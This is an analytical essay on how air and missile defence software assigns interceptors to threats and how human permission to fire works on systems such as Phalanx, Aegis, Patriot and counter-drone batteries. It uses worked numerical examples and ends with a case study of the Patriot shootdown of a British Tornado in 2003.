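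The formula assumes that interceptors miss independently, which is often optimistic. Suppose that in one engagement in ten a bad track makes every interceptor miss, while each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of hitting overall. Two interceptors then both miss about 14% of the time instead of 9%, and the expected loss under the best plan rises from 2.1 to about 2.6.

### Who chose to leave an asset undefended

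If the first asset's value, V₁, is high enough, the best plan leaves the second asset undefended. Assigning a third interceptor to the first missile cuts the expected loss by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × V₁, or 0.063 × V₁. Assigning it to the second missile instead cuts the loss by 2.8. These reductions are equal when V₁ is 2.8 / 0.063, or about 44. If the first asset is worth 40, the software defends both assets. If it is worth 50, the software assigns all three interceptors to the first missile and none to the second.

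Nobody gave an order to abandon the second asset. Staff officers had set the values beforehand, and one who raised a value from 40 to 50 may have considered it a small correction. Engineers had chosen years earlier to add up expected losses. A fourth interceptor would go to the second asset even at a value of 50, so an officer who checked the values against a full launcher would have seen nothing wrong. The operator who approves the plan during the attack sees three launches at a dangerous missile and may not realise that no interceptors are left for the other missile.

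Planners can write limits into the problem to prevent this. Norkin points out that some targets call for near-certain destruction, and adds a ceiling on each threat's chance of getting through. A ceiling of 30% for both missiles would force the battery to send at least one interceptor at each, whatever the assets are worth. If the first asset is worth 100, the ceiling raises the expected loss from 6.7 to 10.2. A commander could reasonably accept the higher loss to avoid leaving the people at the second site undefended. The ceiling is also a form of prior authorisation, but its effect is much easier to foresee than that of changing a value from 40 to 50.

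Norkin also discusses versions that count the cost of the interceptors. In the original example, if each interceptor costs 2.5 on the same scale as the assets, the third is not fired because it would save only 2.1. Someone must therefore price a missile on the same scale as the loss of a defended site and anyone inside it.

Another version ignores asset values and maximises the chance of hitting every threat. Sending two interceptors at the first missile and one at the second then gives a 64% chance of hitting both, the same as the reverse. This goal may suit a ship that a single hit could sink, but it makes little sense for a battery guarding a hospital and a warehouse.

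### Why exact answers become hard

When all the interceptors are identical, the software can find the best plan by assigning them one at a time, each to the threat where it reduces the expected loss most. When they differ, this method can produce a much worse plan than the best one. Suppose two missiles threaten assets worth 10 each. Interceptor A has a 0.9 chance of stopping the first missile and a 0.8 chance of stopping the second. Interceptor B has a 0.8 chance of stopping the first and cannot reach the second. The method assigns A to the first missile, where it reduces the expected loss most. B can then only be assigned to the first missile as well, which leaves the second unopposed and the total expected loss at 10.2. Assigning A to the second missile and B to the first reduces the expected loss to 4.

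The best use of each interceptor depends on where the others go, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. Ten different interceptors and ten threats allow 10 billion plans in which every interceptor has a target. With 20 of each, there are about 10²⁶. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025), a study from the German Aerospace Center, describes the problem as NP-complete, which roughly means that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case exactly in a practical amount of time.

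The problem can still be solved in practice. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2007), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, solved cases with up to 80 weapons and 80 targets exactly, and found almost optimal plans for up to 200 of each within a few seconds. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, claim that their method is faster still. An almost optimal plan is usually good enough, because the values and kill chances are only estimates, and errors in them can easily matter more than the last 1% of improvement in the plan. A bigger problem is that the attack keeps changing after the software has found its plan.

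### Fire, observe, fire again

A battery can fire some of its interceptors, check which threats are still flying and then assign the rest. Norkin shows that firing one at a time until one hits, up to a set maximum, gives the same chance of a kill as firing that maximum together, but uses fewer interceptors on average. With up to three shots, each with a 70% chance of a kill, the overall chance is 97.3% either way, but firing one at a time uses about 1.4 interceptors on average instead of 3.

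In the two-missile example, the battery could fire one interceptor at each missile and keep the third for whichever survives, or for the more dangerous one if both do. This lowers the expected loss from 2.1 to about 1.5. In 49% of attacks, the first two interceptors both hit and the third is never fired.

The time each round takes limits the number of rounds. If an interceptor's flight and the check on its result together take 20 seconds, a ship has time for at most four rounds against a sea-skimming missile that arrives 92 seconds after crossing the horizon. It has time for only one if the missile arrives after 31 seconds. Firing in rounds therefore helps most against slower attackers.

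In *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026), Chen, Xu and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School and Berkeley model an attack as a series of rounds. The defender fires a fixed number of shots in each round and sees the results only when the round ends. They consider three possible goals for the defender: clearing the attack as quickly as possible, maximising the chance of stopping everything by a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible on threats already destroyed. The best plan can depend on which goal the defender chooses.

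In one example, a defender faces three threats and can fire three shots per round, with a deadline of three rounds. A single shot misses the hardest threat 90% of the time, the next hardest 80% and the easiest 10%. To have the best chance of stopping all three, the defender should open with two shots at the hardest threat, one at the next and none at the easiest, because a single later shot will probably destroy it. An observer would see the battery not firing at a missile it could easily hit. If the defender has misjudged the deadline and has time for only one round, that missile is certain to get through.

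Working out the best plan for every possible outcome soon becomes impractical. With 20 threats and 20 shots per round, there are about a million possible sets of surviving threats, and 69 billion ways to divide the shots if all the threats are still flying. Chen and colleagues therefore also study simple rules, including one that spreads the shots as evenly as possible over the surviving threats. An even spread is the best rule for all three goals if the threats are equally hard to hit, or if the defender has no more than two shots per round. But if some threats are very easy to hit and others very hard, it can have a far smaller chance of stopping them all than the best plan.

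Their model requires the defender to fire every available shot in each round, so it cannot be used to work out when to hold some back for a later wave. The two-missile example allows a rough estimate. Firing the third interceptor immediately saves 2.1. Keeping it would save 7 if a later missile is aimed at another asset worth 10 and the battery has nothing else left to fire. Holding it back is therefore better if the chance of such a missile is above 30%. This puts the people at the first asset at greater risk, because the chance that the present missile gets through rises from 9% to 30%.

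The estimate of what will come next may be the least reliable number in the calculation, and it can be hard to spot. Here, a fixed penalty of 2.5 per interceptor has the same effect as forecasting about a 36% chance of another such missile. The French defence company Thales sells a tool meant to make such trade-offs explicit. Thales' *Artificial Intelligence for command and control centers* gives the example of sending drones to identify threats, where the commander must choose between a faster mission and keeping two drones for later. The tool models experts' preferences beforehand and shows how much each criterion influenced its recommendation, so the commander can at least see what to dispute.

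### Assignment policies that learn

Some researchers replace the calculation with a trained program. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) trained one by trial and error in a simulator where 50 explosive drones attack three zones with assigned values of 2, 5 and 10. Four guns defend the zones, and each takes time to turn and half a second to recharge. The sensors misjudge the size and explosive power of some drones. Over 500 simulated attacks, average damage was 40.7% with the trained program and 52.1% with a handwritten rule, a relative reduction of about 22%.

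The gain may be partly due to a weak baseline. The handwritten rule scores each drone by its explosive power, its distance from the zones and the zones' values, but leaves out which way a gun is pointing. The trained policy kept the guns on target 67% of the time, against 53% for the rule, so it probably wasted less time turning them. Palmas did not compare the policy with the kind of optimiser described above.

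The experiment did not test Palmas's further claim that the policy can adapt to different numbers of attackers and different layouts without retraining. Every attack had 50 drones, the guns and zones never moved, and the drones followed preset paths whatever the defence did. The network has inputs for exactly 50 drones, so handling more would require redesigning it.

The policy learned tactics that nobody had programmed, including what Palmas calls a focus on "bottlenecks or sacrificial zones" to shield more valuable targets. Palmas intends the policy to advise operators, who could approve or change its choices, but the experiment involved no operators. The drones start about 100 metres from the nearest zone and the fastest fly at 30 metres per second, so the first can arrive in a little over three seconds, which would hardly give an operator time to check the targets of four guns.

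Autenrieb and Ostermann tried using a general-purpose language model, GPT-4o mini, to assign interceptors to targets. At each step, their program sends the model distances, closing speeds, threat levels and asset priorities as text, and the model returns a list matching interceptors to targets. Ordinary code checks the list and falls back on a conventional solver if the model keeps making errors. In one simulated scenario, ten interceptors stopped all ten targets before any reached the three protected sites. Each query took one to two seconds.

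This is weak evidence that a language model can assign interceptors well. The targets did not manoeuvre, and a conventional algorithm or a random draw supplied the starting plan. The model also had instructions to keep the previous plan unless a change was clearly better. If the starting plan was good, a program that simply repeated it might have done as well. Autenrieb and Ostermann say that conventional methods performed similarly but give no figures. They see an advantage in not having to set weights for distance, urgency and priority in advance. But the model still has to trade these off, and a commander cannot inspect or approve unwritten weights.

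Volkov and colleagues claim that in their simulations, using AI to distribute weapons from a central control system raised the chance of interception by 12–15% over traditional command. They say little about how they measured the gain.

Two recent papers tested people on a related task, identifying objects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy and the general public classified aircraft, then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), participants labelled objects on a simulated radar display as hostile or not, under different workloads. The second study excluded anyone who completed less than 55% of the tasks, which left 18 of 28 people in its first experiment and 14 of 15 in its second, so its results may overstate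 how well the average operator would perform. Reviewing an assignment plan could also be harder than labelling one object, because a reviewer has to notice what the plan leaves out.

### What "adaptive" can mean

People call a system adaptive when it recalculates a plan, when a trained program responds to a new situation, or when somebody retrains the program between attacks. These three kinds of adaptation have very different consequences for a commander's advance approval.

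Re-planning under fixed rules changes the plan but not the formula, values or limits, so a commander who approved those has approved the rules behind every revised plan. Staff can run the same calculation on any imagined attack to see what the battery would do, and investigators can later work out which number determined the decision. The commander may still be surprised, for example if they never noticed the threshold at 44.

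A fixed learned policy also stays the same from one attack to the next, but it has no formula that a person can read. People have to approve it based on test results, which are a weaker guide the more a real attack differs from the tests. Someone who approved Palmas's policy would know roughly how much damage to expect from the simulated swarm, but very little about which zone the policy would give up. The network also produces a probability for each choice of target, and if the software picks at random using those probabilities, the same attack can lead to different assignments.

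If someone updates a model in service, the commander's approval may apply to a version that is no longer in use. Volkov and colleagues retrained their models on data from earlier attacks and report that false positives fell by an average of 16.4% after five rounds. Thales argues that conditions in Ukraine change too fast for armies to send software back to the factory, and proposes tools for retraining, testing and deploying models in headquarters or in the field. In its process, a security specialist checks for poisoned data and an experienced user judges the new model's performance. Thales sells such tools, but its point about speed is plausible. It concedes that defence ministries will have to adapt their approval procedures. Updates also raise the question of when a system needs a new legal review.

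A small update can reverse a decision. Suppose the first asset in the example is worth 30, so the battery defends both. New data then lower the estimated chance that an interceptor stops the first missile from 0.7 to 0.6. The battery now abandons the second asset if the first is worth more than about 29, rather than 44, so all three interceptors go to the first missile. The update may well be correct, but the second asset has lost its defence without anyone changing the asset values.

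The battery's owner could require new approval after each update, or approve in advance a range within which the numbers may move. The owner would need to check the plans that the range produces, since a change from 0.7 to 0.6 looks harmless on its own. If the language model runs on somebody else's server, the provider could also change it without the owner noticing.

### Should software revise the plan by itself?

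A crew cannot do these calculations by hand during a raid. Software that recalculates after each result can reassign an interceptor from a missile just destroyed to one still coming. In the two-missile example, firing in rounds cut the expected loss by more than a quarter and often saved an interceptor for the next attack.

The objection to letting the software revise assignments is that it may adopt a plan nobody foresaw. The commander may assume that it will try to defend everything on the list. It may instead leave an easy target unengaged for a round or leave a whole site undefended, and the commander might have forbidden both if asked.

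Commanders have always delegated choices they could not foresee, and a battery officer with three interceptors and two missiles would also have to decide on the spot. But the officer would know they were making a choice about the second site and could explain it afterwards. Software can log its inputs and the value that determined its choice, which is an advantage over memory, but the log is not evidence that anyone thought about the people at that site.

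A better reply is to set limits, such as Norkin's ceilings, which work well until interceptors run short. If ten sites must each get at least one interceptor and only eight are left, no plan can satisfy the rule, so the software needs another rule for which sites to drop. Commanders may prefer not to write that rule, but then someone else will have set it, if only by leaving a default in the code. Staff can also run thousands of simulated attacks and look for plans they would reject. This can find most of the important thresholds in a fixed formula, but with a learned policy it finds only the problems that arise in the attacks staff thought to simulate.

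Requiring a person to approve each revision is less of a safeguard than it seems. Autenrieb and Ostermann say that assignment programs typically update every one to two seconds. If an operator needs five seconds to read a plan, the software might already have replaced it several times before the operator approves it. Thales promises that "the AI proposes, the human disposes", but it also warns that recommendations arriving at this pace could overload the soldier. The software could freeze the plan while the operator reads it, but this would lose some of the speed that justified re-planning.

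The best plan is sometimes also easy to predict. If the threats are equally hard to hit and the sites equally valuable, Chen and colleagues' even spread is the best rule, and it is simple enough to explain to a commander in one sentence. Effectiveness and predictability conflict most in a mixed raid with few interceptors left, when the best plan is hardest to predict and most likely to leave someone undefended.

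## Who or what gives permission to fire

After a plan matches interceptors to threats, the weapons still need permission to fire. Either a person gives it for a particular target, or it comes from prior authorisation. Some systems can work either way. The US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, for example, which connects a ship's sensors to its weapons, has a setting that determines whether a person must act before it responds. According to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a training text on naval fire control, the system either recommends an engagement to operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons, jams the attacker, launches decoys or does several of these at once.

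### Four firing arrangements

In manual fire, a person both tracks the target and decides whether to shoot. Upgrades to Britain's Rapier missile system in the early 1980s let operators either track a target by hand through an optical sight or leave the tracking to radar, according to Watts and Bode's catalogue. An operator who tracks by hand may notice that the target is friendly, but can follow only one target at a time, and only if it is visible.

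In the next arrangement, an operator approves each engagement. The Phalanx gun's "manual" mode works this way. The gun's computer finds the target, classes it as a threat and shows a signal recommending fire, and the operator then fires. An official statement that a Phalanx was under manual control can therefore be true even if nobody aboard picked out the target or aimed the gun.

With a veto, the system fires unless someone stops it. Germany's MANTIS, a set of guns that protects bases from rockets and shells, detects and engages targets automatically. Watts and Bode quote one description in which the operator "only has to monitor". Operators can shut the system down quickly if it has the wrong target or the situation changes. Its reported response time is four to five seconds, so an operator who spots an error after three seconds has one or two seconds left to prevent the first shots.

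The evidence that an operator can veto a launch can be weak. Watts and Bode describe the operator of France's Crotale NG missile system as having a time-limited veto, but the passage they quote mentions only the ability to override the software's choice of sensor, and switching from a radar to a camera does not stop a missile from launching.

In the last arrangement, the system fires automatically within preset limits and nobody has to be watching. This overlaps with a veto, because a system in automatic mode usually still has an off switch. The switch works as a veto only if a trained person is looking at the right screen and has time to act. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a public fact file on Phalanx, lists a magazine of 1,550 rounds and a rate of fire of 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and aircraft. Continuous fire would empty the magazine in about 21 seconds. A supervisor who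 needed 10 seconds to work out why the gun was firing would stop it after it had used about half its ammunition.

Commanders also limit fire through a weapons control status, which applies in every mode. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. The self-defence exception covers a missile heading for a ship, so a hold order may not prevent a captain from leaving the ship's last-ditch gun on automatic.

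More human involvement does not always mean more judgement. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States paper for the Geneva treaty talks, says that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve the machine's recommendations exercises little judgement, if any. It argues that automating basic tasks can improve judgement by giving the operator more time to understand the situation. That benefit disappears if the time saved is taken up by a growing attack or by more weapons that commanders give the same operator to run.

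### What crews set on Phalanx, Aegis, Trophy and FAAD

Official documents confirm that Phalanx can carry out the whole sequence alone. The Navy's 2021 fact file lists detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment as automatic against anti-ship missiles and high-speed aircraft. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for one of the Navy's research centres, describes such weapons as built to respond automatically, faster than humans can react.

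An older U.S. Navy fact file describes Phalanx as automatic against missiles and aircraft, but as a "man-in-the-loop system" against small fast boats, helicopters, surface mines and small aircraft flown by terrorists. The 2021 file adds drones to the slower targets that the upgraded gun can engage, but does not state which mode crews use against them. RTX, the manufacturer, claims in *Last line of defense* that the same upgrade lets operators track and identify targets visually before engagement. Watts and Bode report that early versions of the upgraded gun needed a person to point it at small boats, but this does not establish whether later versions do.

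The crew's main decision beforehand is therefore which mode to use, and when. The 2021 fact file does not give the speeds, heights or directions that make an object a target in automatic mode. Watts and Bode quote an account from a naval weapons website in which the search radar detects a threat at 10 miles, the fire-control radar locks on at 5 and the gun opens fire at about 2. If these are land miles, a missile travelling at 300 metres per second takes about 43 seconds to get from detection to the first shot, and one at 900 metres per second takes 14. Between lock-on and the first shot, the supervisor has about 16 seconds with the slower missile and 5 with the faster one. The gun then fires until it classifies the target as destroyed and moves on to the next. An operator can stop the engagement with a manual override.

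Even the official evidence is not fully independent of the manufacturer, RTX. The Navy's fact file lists almost the same functions as RTX's page. The Navy also claims that Phalanx is the only close-in weapon in service that can perform all of these functions by itself, but Goalkeeper's maker says much the same about its own gun.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, covers a much larger area and controls several kinds of missile, so its crews have more to set. They write rules called doctrines, which determine how much the system does by itself when a track meets certain conditions, typically on speed, height, course and transponder reply. A reader's notes on *Army of none*, a book by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, describe Aegis operators as rather like programmers. They write and test their doctrines and know them very well, but still do not trust the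 automation except when they have to use it. This account is weak evidence about the average crew because it is second-hand and describes a well-run one.

Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defence, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that Aegis and the Patriot missile system both have automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm human operators. Both can return quickly to human control, which he considers especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. The official American paper of 2018 is less specific. It calls Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot "defensive autonomous weapon systems", but describes their autonomous functions as assisting in targeting.

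In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre objects to citing Aegis as proof that unsupervised weapons are not new. He says the fair comparison would be a crew that switched Aegis to its most automatic setting, pointed the ship at enemy territory and got off. In practice, the people aboard can turn the system off in real time, and they suffer directly if it fails. Their veto matters most before launch, because it is much harder to call back a missile in flight than to stop a gun firing.

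Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles, leaves its crew the least time. A rocket-propelled grenade flying at 250 metres per second from 150 metres away arrives in 0.6 seconds. A person takes about a fifth of a second just to react to a simple signal, so the crew cannot approve each shot, and a veto is hardly more realistic. Trophy's radars detect the projectile, a computer works out its path and a launcher fires a burst of small metal pellets at it. The crew decide when to arm the system, which matters most to soldiers on foot beside the vehicle, who may be close to the interception. The manufacturer, Rafael, claims that Trophy ignores projectiles that will miss and poses little danger to nearby troops.

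Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control (FAAD), which the US Army uses against drones, is at the manual end of the scale. Grigoraș and Mușat call it one of the most advanced counter-drone command systems but write that it too relies on manual steps. In their account of how counter-drone crews work, the operator first decides whether to engage, based on the rules of engagement, the political climate and the tactical situation. The operator then chooses between physical force and jamming. If the drone survives, the operator assigns another weapon. No engagement starts without a person, so no veto is needed, but a drone that nobody gets to will fly on. Grigoraș and Mușat work at Romania's land forces academy, and their only listed reference on FAAD itself is its manufacturer's web page.

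How crews use these settings in combat is mostly secret. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts told a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023 that open sources give a general idea of what such systems could do, but that outsiders usually cannot verify the operator's role in authorising a strike. As an example of better practice, he cited a presentation that American officials gave at the Geneva talks on their land-based C-RAM guns, which covered the automated functions and the operators' role. Other governments could do the same without publishing the exact speeds or distances that trigger fire.

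### How numbers wear away case-by-case approval

An operator who takes 10 seconds to decide about each drone can handle 6 a minute. If 60 drones arrive over 5 minutes, the operator decides about 30 of them, and the other 30 reach their targets without anyone having decided whether to fire.

Earlier warning helps only to some extent. If the operator can start on each drone two minutes before it arrives, the time available for decisions grows from five minutes to about seven, which is enough for 42 drones but leaves 18 without a decision. If false alarms from birds, friendly drones and other harmless objects add another 60 tracks, and the operator has to examine each track to tell them from attacking drones, the operator can decide on only a quarter of the 120 tracks in five minutes.

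The defender could ask the operator to decide in five seconds instead of ten. The operator would then have time to decide on all 60 drones, but decisions made at that pace may amount to the reflexive button-pressing that American officials warned about in 2018. The other options change who decides or what they decide about.

| Option | Result for the 60 drones | What the defender gives up |
|---|---|---|
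| Two operators | All 60 get a decision if the drones are evenly spaced | Scarce trained staff, and one person's view of the whole raid |
| Group approval, with six groups of ten and 30 seconds for each | All 60 get approval within three minutes | A separate check on each object |
| Veto only | The system engages all 60 unless stopped, and the operator checks 30 | Any human decision about the other 30 |
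| Automatic fire within preset limits | The system engages every drone that fits the limits | Correction by someone who can see that the limits do not suit the situation |

Adding a second operator preserves the most human judgement, but two are barely enough. Together they can handle 12 drones a minute, which is the average arrival rate, so if 20 arrive in one minute, 8 have to wait. The two also have to divide the sky between them, or they may both fire at the same drone and leave another alone.

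Group approval works well if everything in the group is hostile. Suppose each track has a 1% chance of not being hostile, independently of the others. A group of ten then has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one object that nobody should shoot at, and if the operator approves all 60 at once, the chance is about 45%. The operator could lower this risk by grouping only tracks that appeared together and fly alike, although a friendly drone returning along the same route might still be included.

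Moving from approval to a veto means that the system fires at objects nobody has examined, instead of holding fire. Suppose 58 of the 60 tracks are attackers and 2 are harmless, and the operator examines half of them at random and makes no mistakes. If each shot needs approval, the defender on average fires at 29 attackers, lets 29 through and fires at no harmless objects. With a veto, the defender fires at all 58 attackers and, on average, at one harmless object.

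Which result is better depends on what the objects are. If each attacker carries 50 kilograms of explosive and the harmless objects are hobby drones, few people would choose approval. If one of the harmless objects is an airliner with 200 people aboard, the veto could easily kill more people than it saves. A sensible compromise would be to send tracks to the operator first when a mistaken shot would do the most harm, and let the system fire at the rest. The software would then have to tell the two groups apart.

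With automatic fire, the length of the permission matters as well as its terms. Work describes an American munition, LOCAAS, that could search an area for missile launchers and attack them by itself. The Pentagon never fielded it because leaders worried about unintended attacks, especially over larger areas or longer missions. The same reasoning applies to a battery set to fire automatically. Suppose a harmless aircraft that fits the firing conditions strays into the battery's zone once every 500 hours on average. The chance of this happening during an eight-hour permission is 1.6%. If nobody reviews the setting for 30 days, the chance is about 76%.

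Permission to fire can also become outdated. The United States considers an attack on an authorised target potentially unintended if the facts change significantly after the authorisation, for instance because the two sides have agreed a ceasefire. American policy therefore requires autonomous weapons to finish an attack within the time commanders intended, and otherwise to stop or ask for further instructions. For a gun left on automatic overnight, permission would expire unless someone renewed it.

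Grigoraș and Mușat propose another division of labour, in which people make the final decision on whether a track is hostile, with help from software, and the system then chooses the weapon and fires. They argue that a person has already confirmed the target by the time the system engages it. This would save the operator the time now spent choosing and activating weapons. But identity is only part of the decision to fire. A correctly identified drone may be over a crowded street when the weapon is ready, or a rescue helicopter may have entered the line of fire. The system would need a rule for such cases. Grigoraș and Mușat claim that the automated steps would be free of human error, but people would write that rule and could make mistakes in it.

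### Counter-drone defence in 2025 and 2026

Ukraine has increased the number of drones it can deal with partly by automating steps other than the decision to attack. Its newer interceptor drones can guide themselves once an operator has given the order. Suppose a pilot who flies an interceptor by hand needs five minutes for each target. A five-minute raid by 60 drones would then take 60 pilots. If choosing a target and giving the order takes 30 seconds and the interceptor does the rest, six operators are enough, and a person still approves every attack. It is unclear how often the operator can call the interceptor off in the last seconds, when its camera may give the best view of what it is about to hit.

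Ukraine also uses a gun system called Sky Sentinel. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, cites a report that the system finds and tracks targets autonomously, provides firing solutions, and has shot down Shahed attack drones and some cruise missiles. A firing solution is a calculation of where to aim, so this description does not show that the gun fires without an order.

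The US Marine Corps fired its Marine Air Defense Integrated System (MADIS) at a drone during an exercise in the Philippines in April 2025. According to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*, the system is small enough to fit on a car. It has radar, cameras, heat sensors and jammers, and can carry Stinger missiles and a 30 mm gun. It tracks threats much faster than a person could, but the article does not specify who orders each shot. In March 2025, the American company Anduril won a $200 million contract to give MADIS more autonomy and a small drone that hunts attackers. The autonomy the Marines want to buy may differ from what their crews are allowed to use.

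Iran's attacks on Israel show that a large raid can leave much less time for some firing decisions than for others. In April 2024 Iran launched about 170 drones, 120 ballistic missiles and some cruise missiles, by Israel's count. The ballistic missiles needed around 12 minutes to arrive, but one person spending 10 seconds on each would have needed 20 minutes. A drone flying 1,500 km at 50 metres per second takes more than eight hours, so American, British, French, Jordanian and Israeli aircraft had time to intercept many of the drones on the way. In effect, the defenders chose the first option in the table and spread the decisions over many aircrew and batteries.

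In June 2025 Iran fired roughly 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones at Israel over 12 days, again by Israeli estimates. These totals do not show how many interceptor launches a person approved. Because missiles arrive in salvos, crews also faced a faster pace than the 12-day average suggests. Defense One reported two months later that American forces could handle the current volume of attacks but increasingly relied on expensive missiles to do so. Faster permission to fire would not reduce that cost unless the system also chose cheaper weapons.

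Golden Dome, the missile shield for the United States that President Trump ordered in January 2025, could leave even less time. The plans include interceptors in orbit that would hit long-range missiles while their engines are still burning, a phase that lasts roughly three to five minutes. Suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds, sensors need 45 to confirm the launch and work out the missile's path, and the interceptor needs 120 to reach it. That leaves 15 seconds for permission. In the first minutes, a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like a missile, and the interceptor would strike its target over or near another country's territory. A president might well want to decide personally, but could do so in 15 seconds only by settling most of the decision beforehand. The orbital interceptors are still only planned, so they suggest how the time for permission may shrink but don't show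 how anyone gives it now.

In systems already in service, software routinely detects and tracks objects, and on ships it also ranks them and recommends weapons. Phalanx's automatic fire against missiles and fast aircraft is well documented. In defence against drones on land, the best-documented automation comes either before the order to fire or after it, as when Ukraine's interceptors guide themselves to their targets. Land systems that choose among many kinds of weapon and fire at drones without human approval exist mostly as proposals and contracts.

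Russia may be an exception. Its arms exporter advertises a fully automatic engagement mode for the Pantsir-S1, a vehicle armed with guns and missiles. Watts and Bode cite unnamed Russian military sources who said in 2020 that front-line units had received software that selects the best tactic against an attack. Some media reports say drones destroyed up to nine exported Pantsirs in Libya in May 2020. The destroyed vehicles may not have been in automatic mode, but a manufacturer's claim that a system can fire by itself is poor evidence that it will stop drones.

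### General Gainey's argument, and where it applies

In August 2025 Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, then head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, argued that drone swarms would soon be large enough to overwhelm existing defences. Opponents such as Russia were also giving drones more autonomy to evade them. He wanted a system that could tell threats apart, positively identify them and then "auto-select the right interceptor" or a non-kinetic alternative. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said.

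Defense One presented Gainey's argument as a case for defences that can act without involving a human. His quoted words are more cautious, because a system can select an interceptor and still wait for a person to approve the launch. He also said that adding sensors, intelligence and people mattered more than using more AI. More people would ease the same shortage of decision time without changing who gives permission. If swarms keep growing, however, defenders will eventually run out of trained operators, and that limit supports Defense One's stronger reading.

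Defense One cites Phalanx as a precedent because the Navy has long used it without asking permission for each shot. It adds that a ship in open water could cause a catastrophe by firing at a boat racing towards it, but is unlikely to. The setting affects both how easily preset limits can separate attackers from everyone else and what happens when they fail.

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves at 300 metres per second or more, and no civilian aircraft does that. A rule based on height, speed and course can therefore identify the missile with few mistakes. Slow drones are much harder to tell apart from civilian aircraft. A Shahed drone flies at about 50 metres per second, a normal speed for a light aircraft. An airliner coming in to land flies at around 70 metres per second and is only about 260 metres up when it is 5 km from the runway. On the radar of a battery defending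 the airport, it would appear low, slow and heading straight for the defended site. A rule broad enough to include every drone could easily include the airliner as well.

The Navy's older fact file suggests that its planners saw this difficulty. They used automatic fire against fast targets but kept a person in the loop for helicopters and small aircraft, the targets most like today's attack drones. Phalanx is therefore a good precedent for firing automatically at missiles, but not at drones over land.

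Mistakes also do more damage in a city. Phalanx fires 150 rounds in a two-second burst, and at sea the ones that miss usually fall into the water. The land version's rounds are designed to self-destruct in the air, but their fragments still fall, as does the wreckage of whatever the gun hits. Holding fire doesn't remove the risk, because a drone that gets through may also kill people. If a drone is heading for a car park and shooting it immediately would bring it down on a school, it may be best to wait a few seconds. To make that decision, the system would need data on what lies below.

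An opinion piece in The American Mind accepts weapons free or weapons tight for autonomous systems at sea, where targets are large and clearly military, but would require weapons hold in a dense city, with a person authorising each engagement. This rule is a sensible starting point, though the piece deals mainly with attacks on ships and ground forces. If 60 drones attacked a city in five minutes, one operator would still never reach 30 of them. Approving each shot would be workable only with more operators, earlier warning or interceptors that need less of the operators' attention.

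This argument relies on the sea being emptier than it sometimes is. Friendly ships, fishing boats and civil air routes can make a stretch of water more like a city. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett malfunctioned in automatic mode while the ship was helping to defend the battleship USS Missouri against Iraqi missiles. By the usual account, the gun fired at a cloud of decoy material that Missouri had released, and a few rounds hit the battleship.

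Authorities can also make the sky over land more like open water by closing it to civil flights. Ukraine has banned them since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, so its crews can treat unknown aircraft with more suspicion than would be workable at a busy airport. Success there would not show that the same automatic settings are safe around airliners. To keep an airport open, authorities could allow automatic fire only in areas that controllers keep clear of traffic, and require a person's approval near the approach paths. The defence would then respond most slowly to an attacker flying along those paths, and the airport's managers would have to decide beforehand when to stop flights.

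## Shootdowns of friendly and civilian aircraft

The five shootdowns that Bode and Watts studied killed 767 people, all but three of them aboard airliners. Official inquiries and an army insider have described four of the five in enough detail to reconstruct what the firing crew saw and did. The exception is Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. A Dutch court convicted three men in 2022 but could not establish who fired the missile or why, so the case is poor evidence about automation.

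### Patriot's two firing modes

In semi-automatic mode, the American Patriot missile system fires only after an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a short-lived American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war missing a warhead would have been far worse than firing at the wrong target. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly jets and airliners. The US Army instructed crews not to use automatic mode when it first fielded Patriot in 1984.

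That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles because they came too fast for an operator to approve each step. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft but no losses, and he thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent. His main technical complaint is that once automatic mode is on, operators have few chances to influence how the software chooses and engages targets.

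Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. He warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has some stake in showing that he was right.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18 in 2003

On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the jet appeared to be heading for the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, thought the jet's transponder had probably lost power.

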